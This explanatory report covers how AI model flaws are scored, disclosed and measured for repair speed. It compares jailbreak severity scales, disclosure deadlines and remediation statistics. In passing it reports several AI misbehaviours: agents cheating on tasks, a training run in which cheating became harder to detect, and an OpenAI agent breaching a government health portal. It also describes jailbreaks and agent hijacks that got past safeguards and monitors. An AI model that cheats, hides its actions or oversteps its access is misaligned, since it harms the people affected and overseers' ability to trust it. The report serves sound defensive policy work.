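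According to Resilient Cyber, a US federal directive no longer uses CVSS scores to set agencies' repair deadlines. Agencies now use SSVC, a decision method based on factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Deadlines based on CVSS alone can waste effort on vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. A government could make the same mistake with jailbreaks if it restricted a model automatically because of a CJS-3 rating. It should also consider evidence that people are misusing the jailbreak.

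Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models. They support the CJS scale and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They note that, at present, one developer might give a finding its top severity rating while another shows little interest in it. If a developer overrules an independent expert's grade, they want its leadership to sign off and the decision to appear in published statistics, so that systematic undergrading would damage the developer's reputation.

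Resilient Cyber's author would prefer an independent body to own the scale, and considers the security nonprofit OWASP the best fit. The author is a founding member of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that OWASP is developing, so this isn't a neutral recommendation. The argument is still good, because a common scale is more credible if the companies it rates can't rewrite it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the developers' own Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. That could prevent each developer from inventing its own scale, but it would leave the industry in control of the shared one.

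### Flaws without an attacker

The jailbreak scales don't work for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or for a model that deceives its users, because no attacker has to discover or weaponize these flaws. On Anthropic's scale, such a flaw would have no capability gain and would count as informational, however many people it hurt. CVSS is little better, since a flattering answer doesn't expose data or take a service offline.

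AIVSS is meant to cover AI risks such as data poisoning and agents that act against their users' intentions. When Resilient Cyber described it, it was still at version 0.8 and focused initially on AI agents.

A score for these flaws would need to reflect how often they happen in normal use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare this rate between models, but severity also depends on the task. An agent that cheats in 8% of runs is a nuisance when tidying a spreadsheet but dangerous when checking the results of a drug trial.

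Engineers in the car industry have long rated possible failures from 1 to 10 on how bad the consequences are, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then multiplied the three ratings. A chatbot that sometimes agrees with patients who want to stop taking essential medicine might get 8 for harm, 3 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, for a score of 192. A chatbot that constantly praises bad poems might get 1, 9 and 4, for a score of 36. These numbers are guesses, but developers could tie each rating to something measurable, such as a range of failure rates.

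The detection rating is especially important for deception. Users can't correct for a false statement they don't notice, and a model that conceals what it did also makes other evidence about its behaviour less reliable. In Google's training run with the misplaced penalty, the cheating became harder to see without becoming less common. A scale that counted only visible failures would have shown an improvement. With a detection rating, the severity score could have risen, if the assessors had checked what the model did as well as what it wrote.

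## How long to wait before publishing a flaw

A finder who has reported a flaw privately still has to decide when to publish it. Publishing before a fix exists can help attackers, but waiting indefinitely lets the vendor keep putting off the repair. Many security researchers therefore give the vendor a deadline with the report, and publish on that date whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

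### What a deadline does

A vendor pays the whole cost of a repair but suffers only part of the damage from an attack, since much of it falls on customers. Without outside pressure, the vendor will therefore tend to fix flaws later than its customers would want. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic analysis, models the private period before publication as a way to influence the vendor. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, sets the length of this period, which affects how fast the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is. Speed and quality can conflict, because a vendor in a hurry may test less.

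The deadline works mainly as a threat. A vendor that believes the finder will publish will usually try to fix the flaw in time, so the finder rarely has to expose an unfixed one. Vendors learn to ignore the deadline if the finder keeps extending it.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested in 2010 whether publishing a vulnerability speeds up its repair. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment, depending on whether the public already knew about the vulnerability. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day has a 50% chance of releasing one within 69 days. Raising the daily chance to 2.5% shortens that to about 27 days.

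Nobody assigned disclosure at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between the vulnerabilities. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public vulnerabilities than those only they knew about. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately and that vendors fix those first.

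After adjusting for severity, vendor size and other factors, the blogger concludes that patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. But the first model's printed output seems to show the opposite, because the average effect of private disclosure is positive, and a positive coefficient in this type of model means patches arrive sooner. The blogger also admits the model fits the data very poorly. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the 2010 result, but it is too rough to overturn it.

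### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Vendors took over six months to fix many of the vulnerabilities and never fixed some of them.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* now gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If they release a patch in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the details follow on day 77. A vendor that expects to miss the deadline can get up to 14 more days if it commits to releasing a patch within those days. Without a patch or an extension, Project Zero publishes on day 90.

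The team rarely makes exceptions to these rules. It lists ten extensions among 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and the related chip flaw Meltdown, which the team published after 216 days.

By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported to them within its deadline. The team also reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates. Both vendors might have improved without a deadline. Project Zero understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that have no deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other finders reported, and that part would shrink if every finder set a deadline.

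Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed vulnerability barely helps attackers. A typical report covers only one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. That argument is weaker now that AI models can quickly turn a newly found vulnerability into working attack code. It is weaker still for jailbreaks, because a working prompt may be all an attacker needs.

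In July 2025 the team started a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. Each announcement names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Many vendors supply code to other companies, which can take a long time to pass a fix on to their own customers (Willis, 2025). An early announcement lets those companies know a fix may be coming and makes it harder for a vendor to let the deadline pass unnoticed.

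### Shorter windows for bugs found by AI

AI models now find large numbers of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and the companies that run these models are shortening the time they keep a vulnerability private. Their policies cover bugs in other people's products, such as an image library or an operating system, but not flaws in the AI models themselves.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs, and to 45 for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). Google's Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day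 Disclosure Deadline*, 2026).

| Finder's policy | Default limit | If attackers already use the bug | Wait between patch and full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero until February 2027 | 90 days, with up to 14 more if a patch is close | 7 days, with up to 3 more | 30 days |
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, with 14 more on request if the vendor is making progress | 7 days, with 7 more on request | 30 days |
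| OpenAI's 2025 policy | None | OpenAI may publish | None stated |

IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the change, summarises Anthropic's reasoning. A 90-day period made sense when a vulnerability could stay private for a long time and two researchers were unlikely to find the same one. AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same vulnerability, and may also help vendors produce fixes faster.

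Suppose someone else used to have a 10% chance of finding a given vulnerability within 90 days. If AI makes rediscovery five times as frequent, that chance rises to about 41%. Cutting the disclosure window to 30 days lowers it to about 16%, and returning it to 10% would take an 18-day window. The risk of rediscovery therefore always favors a shorter window, so how short it can be has to depend on how fast people can make and install repairs.

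Open-source maintainers may already be overloaded. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been recent, and projects may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. Anthropic tries to help by having people check its reports, suggesting patches where it can and agreeing on a manageable pace with each project. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

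Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own 90-day deadline. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list of these reports, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten findings were past the deadline and still unpublished. According to IT之家, Anthropic has given maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious bugs and will start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027. If many are still unfixed by then, Anthropic will have to either publish them and put the software's users at risk, or postpone again and show that its deadlines are negotiable.

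### OpenAI's plan and the PHP vulnerabilities

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the bug or the vendor isn't responding. This flexibility helps when a bug is hard to fix, but a vendor that doesn't know when OpenAI will publish has less reason to hurry.

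In August 2026 the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. Wiz, another security company, independently found the same vulnerability and a second one. This is the kind of rediscovery Anthropic worries about, although one case can't show how common it is. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and other companies to prepare fixes and protections before disclosure.

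OpenAI then proposed a five-stage process for vulnerabilities of this kind, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get an early warning. A hosting provider, for instance, might test a temporary mitigation.
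3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers warn more distributors and operators.
5. After releasing the patch, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about a bug early, taking into account each organisation's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The responders would reconsider the timetable if the bug leaked, attackers started using it, a public patch revealed it or repair delays increased the risk to users. OpenAI has not decided how long the process should take and has asked maintainers and others for their views.

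Early warnings protect more people, but each additional recipient could leak the flaw. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, telling 20 of them gives an 18% chance that at least one will. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies in the PHP case kept the secret for most of the two months, but the process broke down at the end. Many websites went offline as a precaution, and companies then rushed to install the patches.

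The PHP response took about twice as long as Anthropic's new limit for serious bugs, even with help from several large companies. Anthropic's policy allows more time for unusually complex fixes and for problems that affect many projects. A 30-day limit is probably reasonable for a bug in one well-staffed product, but software that thousands of companies build into their own systems will often need an exception.

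The CVE Program's pilot for leading AI companies has a much shorter waiting period of 72 hours, which applies to assigning a CVE identifier, not to repairing the bug. When one of these companies finds a bug in a product whose supplier isn't a numbering authority, it must tell the supplier that it can choose who assigns the identifier. If no other authority has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company may do so and publish the record itself.

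That rule alone would let a company publish a record of an unfixed bug three days after reporting it. But the pilot also requires companies to run a coordinated disclosure process and minimise avoidable exposure of unpatched bugs. The sensible way to follow all these rules is to assign the number early and hold back the record until there is a fix or the disclosure window ends.

### Transluce's limit for AI flaws

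None of these deadlines applies when an outsider reports a flaw to an AI company, so a finder who wants one usually has to set it themselves. Anthropic, for example, gives other vendors 30 days to fix a serious bug, but finders in its own public bounty must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and it states no limit on that wait.

Transluce, one of the labs assessing OpenAI's models, divides flaws into two categories in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. One of these, a *security vulnerability*, is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious actors could soon use to cause concrete harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. This definition is broader than usual because it includes universal jailbreaks and a few other severe safeguard failures. For a publicly available system, Transluce will generally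 publish within 60 days of telling the developer. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

Most of the problems Transluce finds are *behavioural flaws*, such as sycophancy, manipulation and deception. It decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to warn the developer first. Its staff ask whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time before publication, and whether keeping the flaw secret until then would help or harm public safety. If publication would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much, there is little reason to wait.

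Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer researchers no safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against them. This gives developers a reason to offer safe harbor, but it could hurt users, who didn't choose the developer's policy and would be exposed while the developer worked on a fix.

### Four flaws, four timetables

Suppose a hosted chatbot sometimes shows one customer's files to another. The developer can probably repair the code or disconnect the feature, and has good reason to do so quickly. Secrecy helps because attackers could use the details to collect more files. Sixty days is more than enough time for this. The fix protects every user as soon as it goes live, so the finder doesn't need to wait another 30 days for people to install it. If the model itself has memorised private data, a lasting repair may require retraining, but the developer can try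 to filter that data out of the model's answers in the meantime.

A universal jailbreak that produces detailed help with weapons also calls for private notice to the developer, who can often block the reported technique within the window. The hard case is a developer that does nothing for 60 days. When a software vendor refuses to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the technical details, reasoning that the vendor no longer considers the bug a security problem. Doing the same with a weapons jailbreak would endanger the public because of a decision the developer made.

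Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would do more harm than good. Transluce could still publish a warning that names the developer, gives the date of the report and describes the results in general terms. An announcement like the one Project Zero makes in the first week could put some pressure on the developer even earlier. Such an announcement probably wouldn't help attackers much, since most already assume that leading models have some jailbreaks.

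Transluce may keep some of the prompts private even after the developer says it has fixed the jailbreak, to check that the fix works on more than the reported examples.

The same tests usually favour publishing findings about sycophancy early. There may be no specific fix, and a developer is unlikely to solve the problem in two months. Nobody needs a secret method to exploit it, and users who know about it can be more sceptical when a chatbot praises their business plan or agrees with their medical theory. A few days' notice would still let the developer point out mistakes in the research. A longer delay makes more sense if the sycophancy came with a recent update, because the developer may be able to restore the previous version quickly.

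A dangerous flaw in downloadable weights is the hardest of the four, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have. Under Transluce's definition, a flaw with no feasible fix isn't a security vulnerability, however dangerous it is, so the usual 60-day limit wouldn't apply. In that case, whether secrecy helps depends on who is at risk.

If a flaw in an open-weight model lets the person running it get help with a biological weapon, publishing the method mainly benefits people who want that help. The finder should tell the developer, the sites that host the weights and probably the government, and may never publish the details. Transluce mentions open-weight models as a case in which it may withhold such information. But if the flaw is a hidden backdoor that makes the model leak its operator's data, the operators are in danger. They can protect themselves if they stop using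 the model, so they need to be warned quickly even though no fix exists. The warning can identify the affected files without explaining how to trigger the backdoor.

### When one developer's fix exposes another

A deadline is simpler when only one company has to fix the flaw. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to one developer, which blocks it in ten days and agrees to let her publish the method. If the jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, and the competitor first learns about it from her article, the competitor has no time to protect its users before the method is public.

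Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and the mitigations they discover. Transluce's policy allows it to tell other developers, and platforms that host affected systems, when it reasonably believes a security vulnerability will transfer to their systems. Project Zero's objection to sharing reports is less persuasive here because it mostly concerns organisations that want to know about someone else's unfinished patch, whereas each of these developers has its own model to fix.

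Finders can't always know which models a flaw affects, and some developers may not allow the testing needed to find out. A reasonable approach is to test the leading models where possible and notify every affected developer on the same day, with the same deadline. If the finder discovers another affected model in week seven of a 60-day window, its developer should get extra time, but the finder could still publish a general warning on the original date.

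The more developers a flaw affects, the less likely it is that all of them will fix it in time. If each of four developers has an independent 90% chance of fixing a flaw within 60 days, all four will succeed only about 66% of the time. Waiting for the slowest would remove most of the pressure that a deadline creates, but publishing the full method on the agreed date would expose the customers of any company that was late. The finder could instead name the developers that have and haven't fixed the flaw, and keep the method private until the last one has finished. A coordination centre could do this more consistently than individual researchers.

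### Telling the people affected

Victims of a breach should be told about it even during the private period before publication. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

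At least two months therefore passed between the breach and the notice. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time, since it discovered several of its other cases late. A developer can't warn anyone about a breach it doesn't know about, so it is fairest to judge its conduct by the time from discovery to notice. The time from breach to notice is still what matters to the victim, and a developer can shorten it by monitoring its agents better.

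Once OpenAI knew, the usual reasons for secrecy didn't justify waiting to tell the government, because a private message to the portal's operator wouldn't have given attackers a method. The message would have let the operator check its logs, find out what the agent had accessed and close any weakness that had let the agent in. OpenAI could have sent a short warning before it fully understood why its agent had misbehaved, and a better explanation later.

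The breach may also have involved two separate flaws. One was in the agent, and OpenAI had to correct it. If the agent got in through a vulnerability in the portal, that was a second flaw, which OpenAI had in effect found and the government had to fix. It would then make sense for OpenAI to report the vulnerability immediately, give the government time to repair the portal, and then publish an account of the agent's behaviour even if the model was not yet completely fixed. Other organisations could use that account to check whether the same agent had visited their systems.

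## Measuring how fast AI flaws are fixed

A disclosure deadline limits how long a vendor can keep a flaw private, but customers also want to know how long repairs usually take. Software companies often report the mean time to remediate. An AI developer could publish the same measure, but even an accurate figure could be badly misleading.

### When the clock starts and stops

The time to remediate a flaw is *T* = *c* − *s*, where *s* is the date of a starting event and *c* is the date of a closing event. The mean time to remediate *n* flaws is (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ) / *n*. The hard part is choosing the two events.

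Suppose a developer releases a chatbot with a flaw that nobody has noticed. A researcher discovers the flaw on day 50, confirms it and reports it on day 57. The developer acknowledges the report on day 60 and mitigates the flaw on day 62 by blocking the reported wording. On day 80 it releases a retrained model that fixes the flaw, and by day 85 the last business customers have switched to that model. On day 95 an outside tester confirms that the flaw is gone.

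| Clock starts at | Mitigation (day 62) | Fix (day 80) | Fix reaches all users (day 85) | Verified fix (day 95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction (day 0) | 62 days | 80 days | 85 days | 95 days |
| Discovery (day 50) | 12 days | 30 days | 35 days | 45 days |
| Report (day 57) | 5 days | 23 days | 28 days | 38 days |
| Acknowledgement (day 60) | 2 days | 20 days | 25 days | 35 days |

The developer could truthfully say that it took 2 days, and a critic could truthfully say 95.

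The time since a flaw was introduced shows how long users were exposed, but finding that date would mean testing every older version of the model. Only the finder knows when they discovered the flaw, and an attacker may have discovered it earlier. The date of the report is the best starting point for judging a developer's speed, because the finder and the developer both have a copy of the report. If the measurement started at acknowledgement, a month in which the developer left the report unread would not count. The difference would be small for a developer that met a target like OpenAI's, which is to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days.

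The event that ends the measurement matters just as much. As Willis argues, a flaw isn't fixed for users until they have installed the update. In September 2025 Project Zero reported a flaw in image software to Samsung, which fixed it after 36 days. The first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, got it after 57 days, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*.

### Flaws that are still open

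The mean time to close a flaw can include only flaws that have already been closed. The flaws that close first are mostly the easy ones, so at any given time the mean understates how long flaws take to close.

A developer with ten reported flaws might have fixed six of them, after 2, 5, 9, 20, 45 and 90 days, while the other four are still open after 10, 30, 120 and 200 days. The mean time to fix the six flaws is 28.5 days and the median is 14.5, but two of the unfixed flaws have already been open longer than any of the six took to fix.

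This also gives developers an incentive to leave their hardest flaws unfixed. If the developer fixed all four open flaws today, its mean time to fix would rise from 28.5 days to 53.1, making it look slower than if it had left them open.

Leaving out the open flaws throws away information, because a flaw that has been open for 120 days certainly took more than 119 to fix. Statisticians call such a flaw a *censored case*. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier method. This method estimates *S*(*t*), the share of flaws still open after *t* days:

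*S*(*t*) = the product, over all fix times up to *t*, of (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of flaws fixed at that time, and *n* is the number still open and under observation just before it. A censored flaw counts towards *n* only up to its present age.

| Day of fix | Fixed (*d*) | Open just before (*n*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | Estimated share still open, *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.900 | 90% |
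| 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.889 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 | 70% |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 0.833 | 58% |
| 45 | 1 | 4 | 0.750 | 44% |
| 90 | 1 | 3 | 0.667 | 29% |

Between days 9 and 20, *n* falls by two because one flaw was fixed on day 9 and another is only 10 days old, so we don't yet know whether it will still be open on day 20. The median is day 45, the first day on which the estimated share falls to half or below. This is more than three times the closed-case median. About 29% of flaws remain open after 90 days.

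Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. By one standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure runs from about 5% to 61%. A developer with only a handful of serious flaws a year should therefore publish the individual dates as well as the curve.

The method assumes that flaws still under observation are as likely to be fixed as older flaws were at the same age. This assumption fails if recently reported flaws are harder to fix, or if analysts treat a refusal to fix a flaw as a censored case. Suppose the developer had refused to fix the flaws listed at 10 and 30 days. Those flaws should count as open throughout, because nobody is working on them. The estimated share still open after 90 days then rises from 29% to 40%.

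### One jailbreak and forty variants

Suppose a developer's only jailbreak takes 60 days to fix, so its mean fix time is 60 days. Over the same period, its staff also find 40 slightly reworded variants and block each in a day. If each variant counts as a flaw, the mean drops to 100/41, or about 2.4 days, although the original jailbreak still took 60 days to fix.

The Kaplan-Meier method doesn't help here. It would give a median of one day, because 40 of the 41 cases closed after one day. Any statistic about repair times first requires a rule for when two flaws count as the same, and the developer should not be free to change that rule from one quarter to the next.

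Automated testing could make this problem much worse. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent so that the company can patch them before anyone uses them. This is good security practice, but such a system might find hundreds of attacks that the same team can block quickly. Combining them with reports from outsiders would obscure how long the slower repairs take. Developers should publish separate repair times for flaws they found themselves and those reported by others.

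### What the software figures measure

There are many statistics on how quickly software flaws are fixed, but they measure different things. Project Zero measures the time from its private report to the vendor's fix. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline that year, though 14% of flaws needed the extra grace period.

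Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the dates for flaws it reported in 2026. By 3 November, 57 had a recorded fix time, with a mean of 48 days and a median of 42. The equivalent list for the second half of 2025 has a mean of 81 days. The 2026 mean is about 40% lower, but this may not mean that vendors are fixing flaws faster.

But 50 of the 2026 flaws were still open, compared with one on the 2025 list when the team last updated it. The Kaplan-Meier median is 71 days for 2026 and 75 for 2025, so vendors have hardly become faster. About 20% of the 2026 flaws are estimated to remain open after 90 days. Six had passed their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Pixel and Android products.

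Averaging only the flaws that have been fixed can understate how long fixes take. On 25 August 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image software. By November, Apple had fixed two after 20 days and two after 62, an average of 41 days, but the other ten were still open after 70 days. Apple also fixed eight flaws from several batches on the same day in October, presumably in one update, so the 107 flaws on the list are not independent evidence of how fast vendors work.

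Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) measures how long software customers take to patch vulnerabilities on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which contains those that attackers have used. In 2025 data from more than 13,000 organisations, the median time from detecting a listed vulnerability to patching it on every affected machine was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier.

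Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in their systems, down from 38%. The 43-day figure can only cover vulnerabilities that organisations finished patching, so it leaves out most of them. The typical organisation also had 16 listed vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11, which probably explains some of the delay.

Verizon also published a survival curve for *instances*, each of which is one vulnerability on one machine. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open after 28 days, and the share still open levelled off at about 9%. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because a company that patches 99 machines in a week and the last one after two months closes nearly all its instances quickly but takes two months to fix the vulnerability.

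Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied the data and sells tools that automate repairs. He starts the survival curve when CISA adds a vulnerability to its list, whereas Verizon's text starts it at detection. Those dates can be far apart. In 2025 organisations patched 63.7 million instances, about 12% of the total, before CISA listed the vulnerability, so measuring from the listing date would give those instances a negative repair time.

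A listing date can also move for reasons unrelated to repair. According to Rapid7 (2026), the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on CISA's list fell in 2025. If CISA lists a vulnerability a week earlier and companies patch it on the same day they would have anyway, their repair time measured from listing is a week longer. This could explain some of the apparent slowdown in 2025, if Abbasi describes the curve correctly.

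Shares and totals can move in opposite directions too. In 2022, about 45% of instances, or 31 million, were still open after 28 days. In 2025, companies were working faster and the share was down to 35%, but that was 184 million instances, about six times as many as in 2022.

Older and broader datasets show longer fix times. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) found that half of vulnerabilities took at least 90 days to fix and that 18% were still open after a year. It counted all kinds of vulnerability, including many that nobody was in a hurry to fix. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* estimated that the typical organisation can fix only about one in ten of the vulnerabilities in its systems. Companies took about 15 times as long to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Oracle, HP and IBM products as in Microsoft's, so the mix of products a company uses can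 affect its fix times more than the diligence of its staff does.

The largest gap between counting only resolved problems and counting all of them comes from Cobalt, a company that tests its clients' security by attacking their systems. The problems that clients resolved took a mean of 67 days. Counting unresolved ones too, Cobalt and Cyentia estimated that it takes 3.2 years for half of all findings to be resolved, more than 17 times as long. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives an equivalent figure of about five months across 500 organisations, and warns that a company's mean repair time can improve without its exposure falling.

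| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | Includes open cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2026, closed cases | Report to vendor | Vendor's fix | Mean 48 days | No |
| Project Zero, 2026, Kaplan-Meier | Report to vendor | Vendor's fix | Median 71 days | Yes |
| Verizon, full patching | Detection in an organisation | Last affected machine patched | Median 43 days | No |
| Verizon, survival curve | Detection, or CISA's listing | One machine patched | 35% open after 28 days | Yes |
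| Cyentia, 2019 | Discovery in an organisation | Repair | Half take at least 90 days | Yes |
| Cobalt, mean | Security test | Client resolves the problem | 67 days | No |
| Cobalt, half-life | Security test | Client resolves the problem | 3.2 years | Yes |

Developers of hosted models should compare themselves with Project Zero's figures, because their customers mostly don't have to install fixes. Verizon's figures are a better guide to what happens after a developer fixes a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

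### The few AI cases with dates

In July 2025, the US government's CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

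CAISI at first thought that other protections in the product would stop anyone from exploiting the vulnerabilities. It later got past those protections by combining the two vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, which worked about half the time. The one business day runs from CAISI's report of this working attack. CAISI had noticed the vulnerabilities earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say when.

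OpenAI also doesn't explain what the fix changed. The attack needed both conventional software bugs and a model that could be misled, so fixing the bugs alone would have stopped it. If that is all OpenAI did, the one-day repair shows how quickly it can correct code, but little about how long it takes to make an agent harder to hijack.

Two security companies have published dates for other flaws in OpenAI's products. Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Zenity found a vulnerability it named AgentForger, which let an attacker give tasks to a hidden agent in the victim's account. Townsend, writing in SecurityWeek, reports that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed it "within three days". The dates he gives, 4 June and 8 June 2026, are four days apart.

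Both versions could be right. If OpenAI accepted the report on 5 June, the fix came three days after acceptance and four days after the report. Only two of those four days were business days, because 4 June was a Thursday. The difference between two, three and four days matters little to users here, but average repair times would not be comparable unless everyone started from the same event and counted the same kind of days.

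The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI fixed some of the reported flaws by changing the product, some by changing how it enforces its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. It would be useful to know how long each kind of repair took, but OpenAI gives no dates for individual reports.

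These cases show that an AI company can sometimes fix a serious flaw in days. They can't show how long it usually takes:

- All three dated repairs were at one company, and the finders were a government body and two security firms whose reports would get attention.
- They were security vulnerabilities in agent products, not cases of sycophancy, deception or harmful advice.
- Everyone involved had a reason to publicise a quick repair. OpenAI wanted to show that its partnership with government worked, and Aurascape announced its finding in a press release that also promoted its product.
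- All of them were closed. Finders rarely publish the details of a flaw while it is open, so slow cases reach the public late or never.

The public record could look the same if a developer had fixed these flaws quickly but left 200 others open. A complete dataset would also include cases like the jailbreak report that xAI never answered, and would count them as censored unless someone confirmed a fix. Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 jailbreak also has public dates, but it wasn't routine because a government order had taken the model offline.

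### Checking that a fix worked

A developer can close a case by declaring the flaw fixed, so the reliability of a repair time depends on how well the fix was tested. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. Even if OpenAI had changed nothing, a single attempt after the repair would have had about a 50% chance of failing, and five attempts would have had about a 3% chance of all failing.

Ruling out a rare failure takes many tries. If a model never fails in 300 independent tries, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable if the flaw is flattering users, but not if it is a weapons jailbreak that an attacker can keep retrying.

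Repeating one prompt 300 times tests only that prompt, and close variants may still work after a fix. Testers can check for this by holding some variants back from the developer. Suppose a finder writes 40 variants of a jailbreak and gives 20 to the developer and the other 20 to an independent tester. Before the fix, both sets succeed in 55% of tries. If the developer's set drops to 1% afterwards and the held-back set to 2%, the fix probably works against the technique and not just the examples the developer saw. If the held-back set still succeeds in 40% of tries, the developer has mostly blocked the examples it was given, and the case should stay open.

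Once the developer has seen the held-back examples, it could train on them too, so the tester needs new ones for the next round. The tester should also avoid holding back only the variants that look hardest. Randomly splitting one pool of variants makes the two sets comparable.

The UK institute found a set of universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used that set both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. Better results on the same jailbreaks can't show how well the monitors handle new ones, but the institute provided other evidence by continuing to attack the improved system. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing.

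A retest should also include harmless requests, because the fix may block some of them. The tester can run several thousand harmless requests before and after the fix and compare the refusal rates.

### A minimum record for each flaw

Outsiders could calculate most of these statistics if developers published a short record for each serious flaw. The records wouldn't need to include any prompts or harmful answers. A record for an imaginary jailbreak might contain the following:

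| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | Reported 3 March, acknowledged 5 March, mitigated 9 March, fixed 20 March, verified 2 April |
| Found by | An outside researcher |
| What counts as one flaw | One technique, with 40 known variants |
| Severity | Medium on arrival, with no later change |
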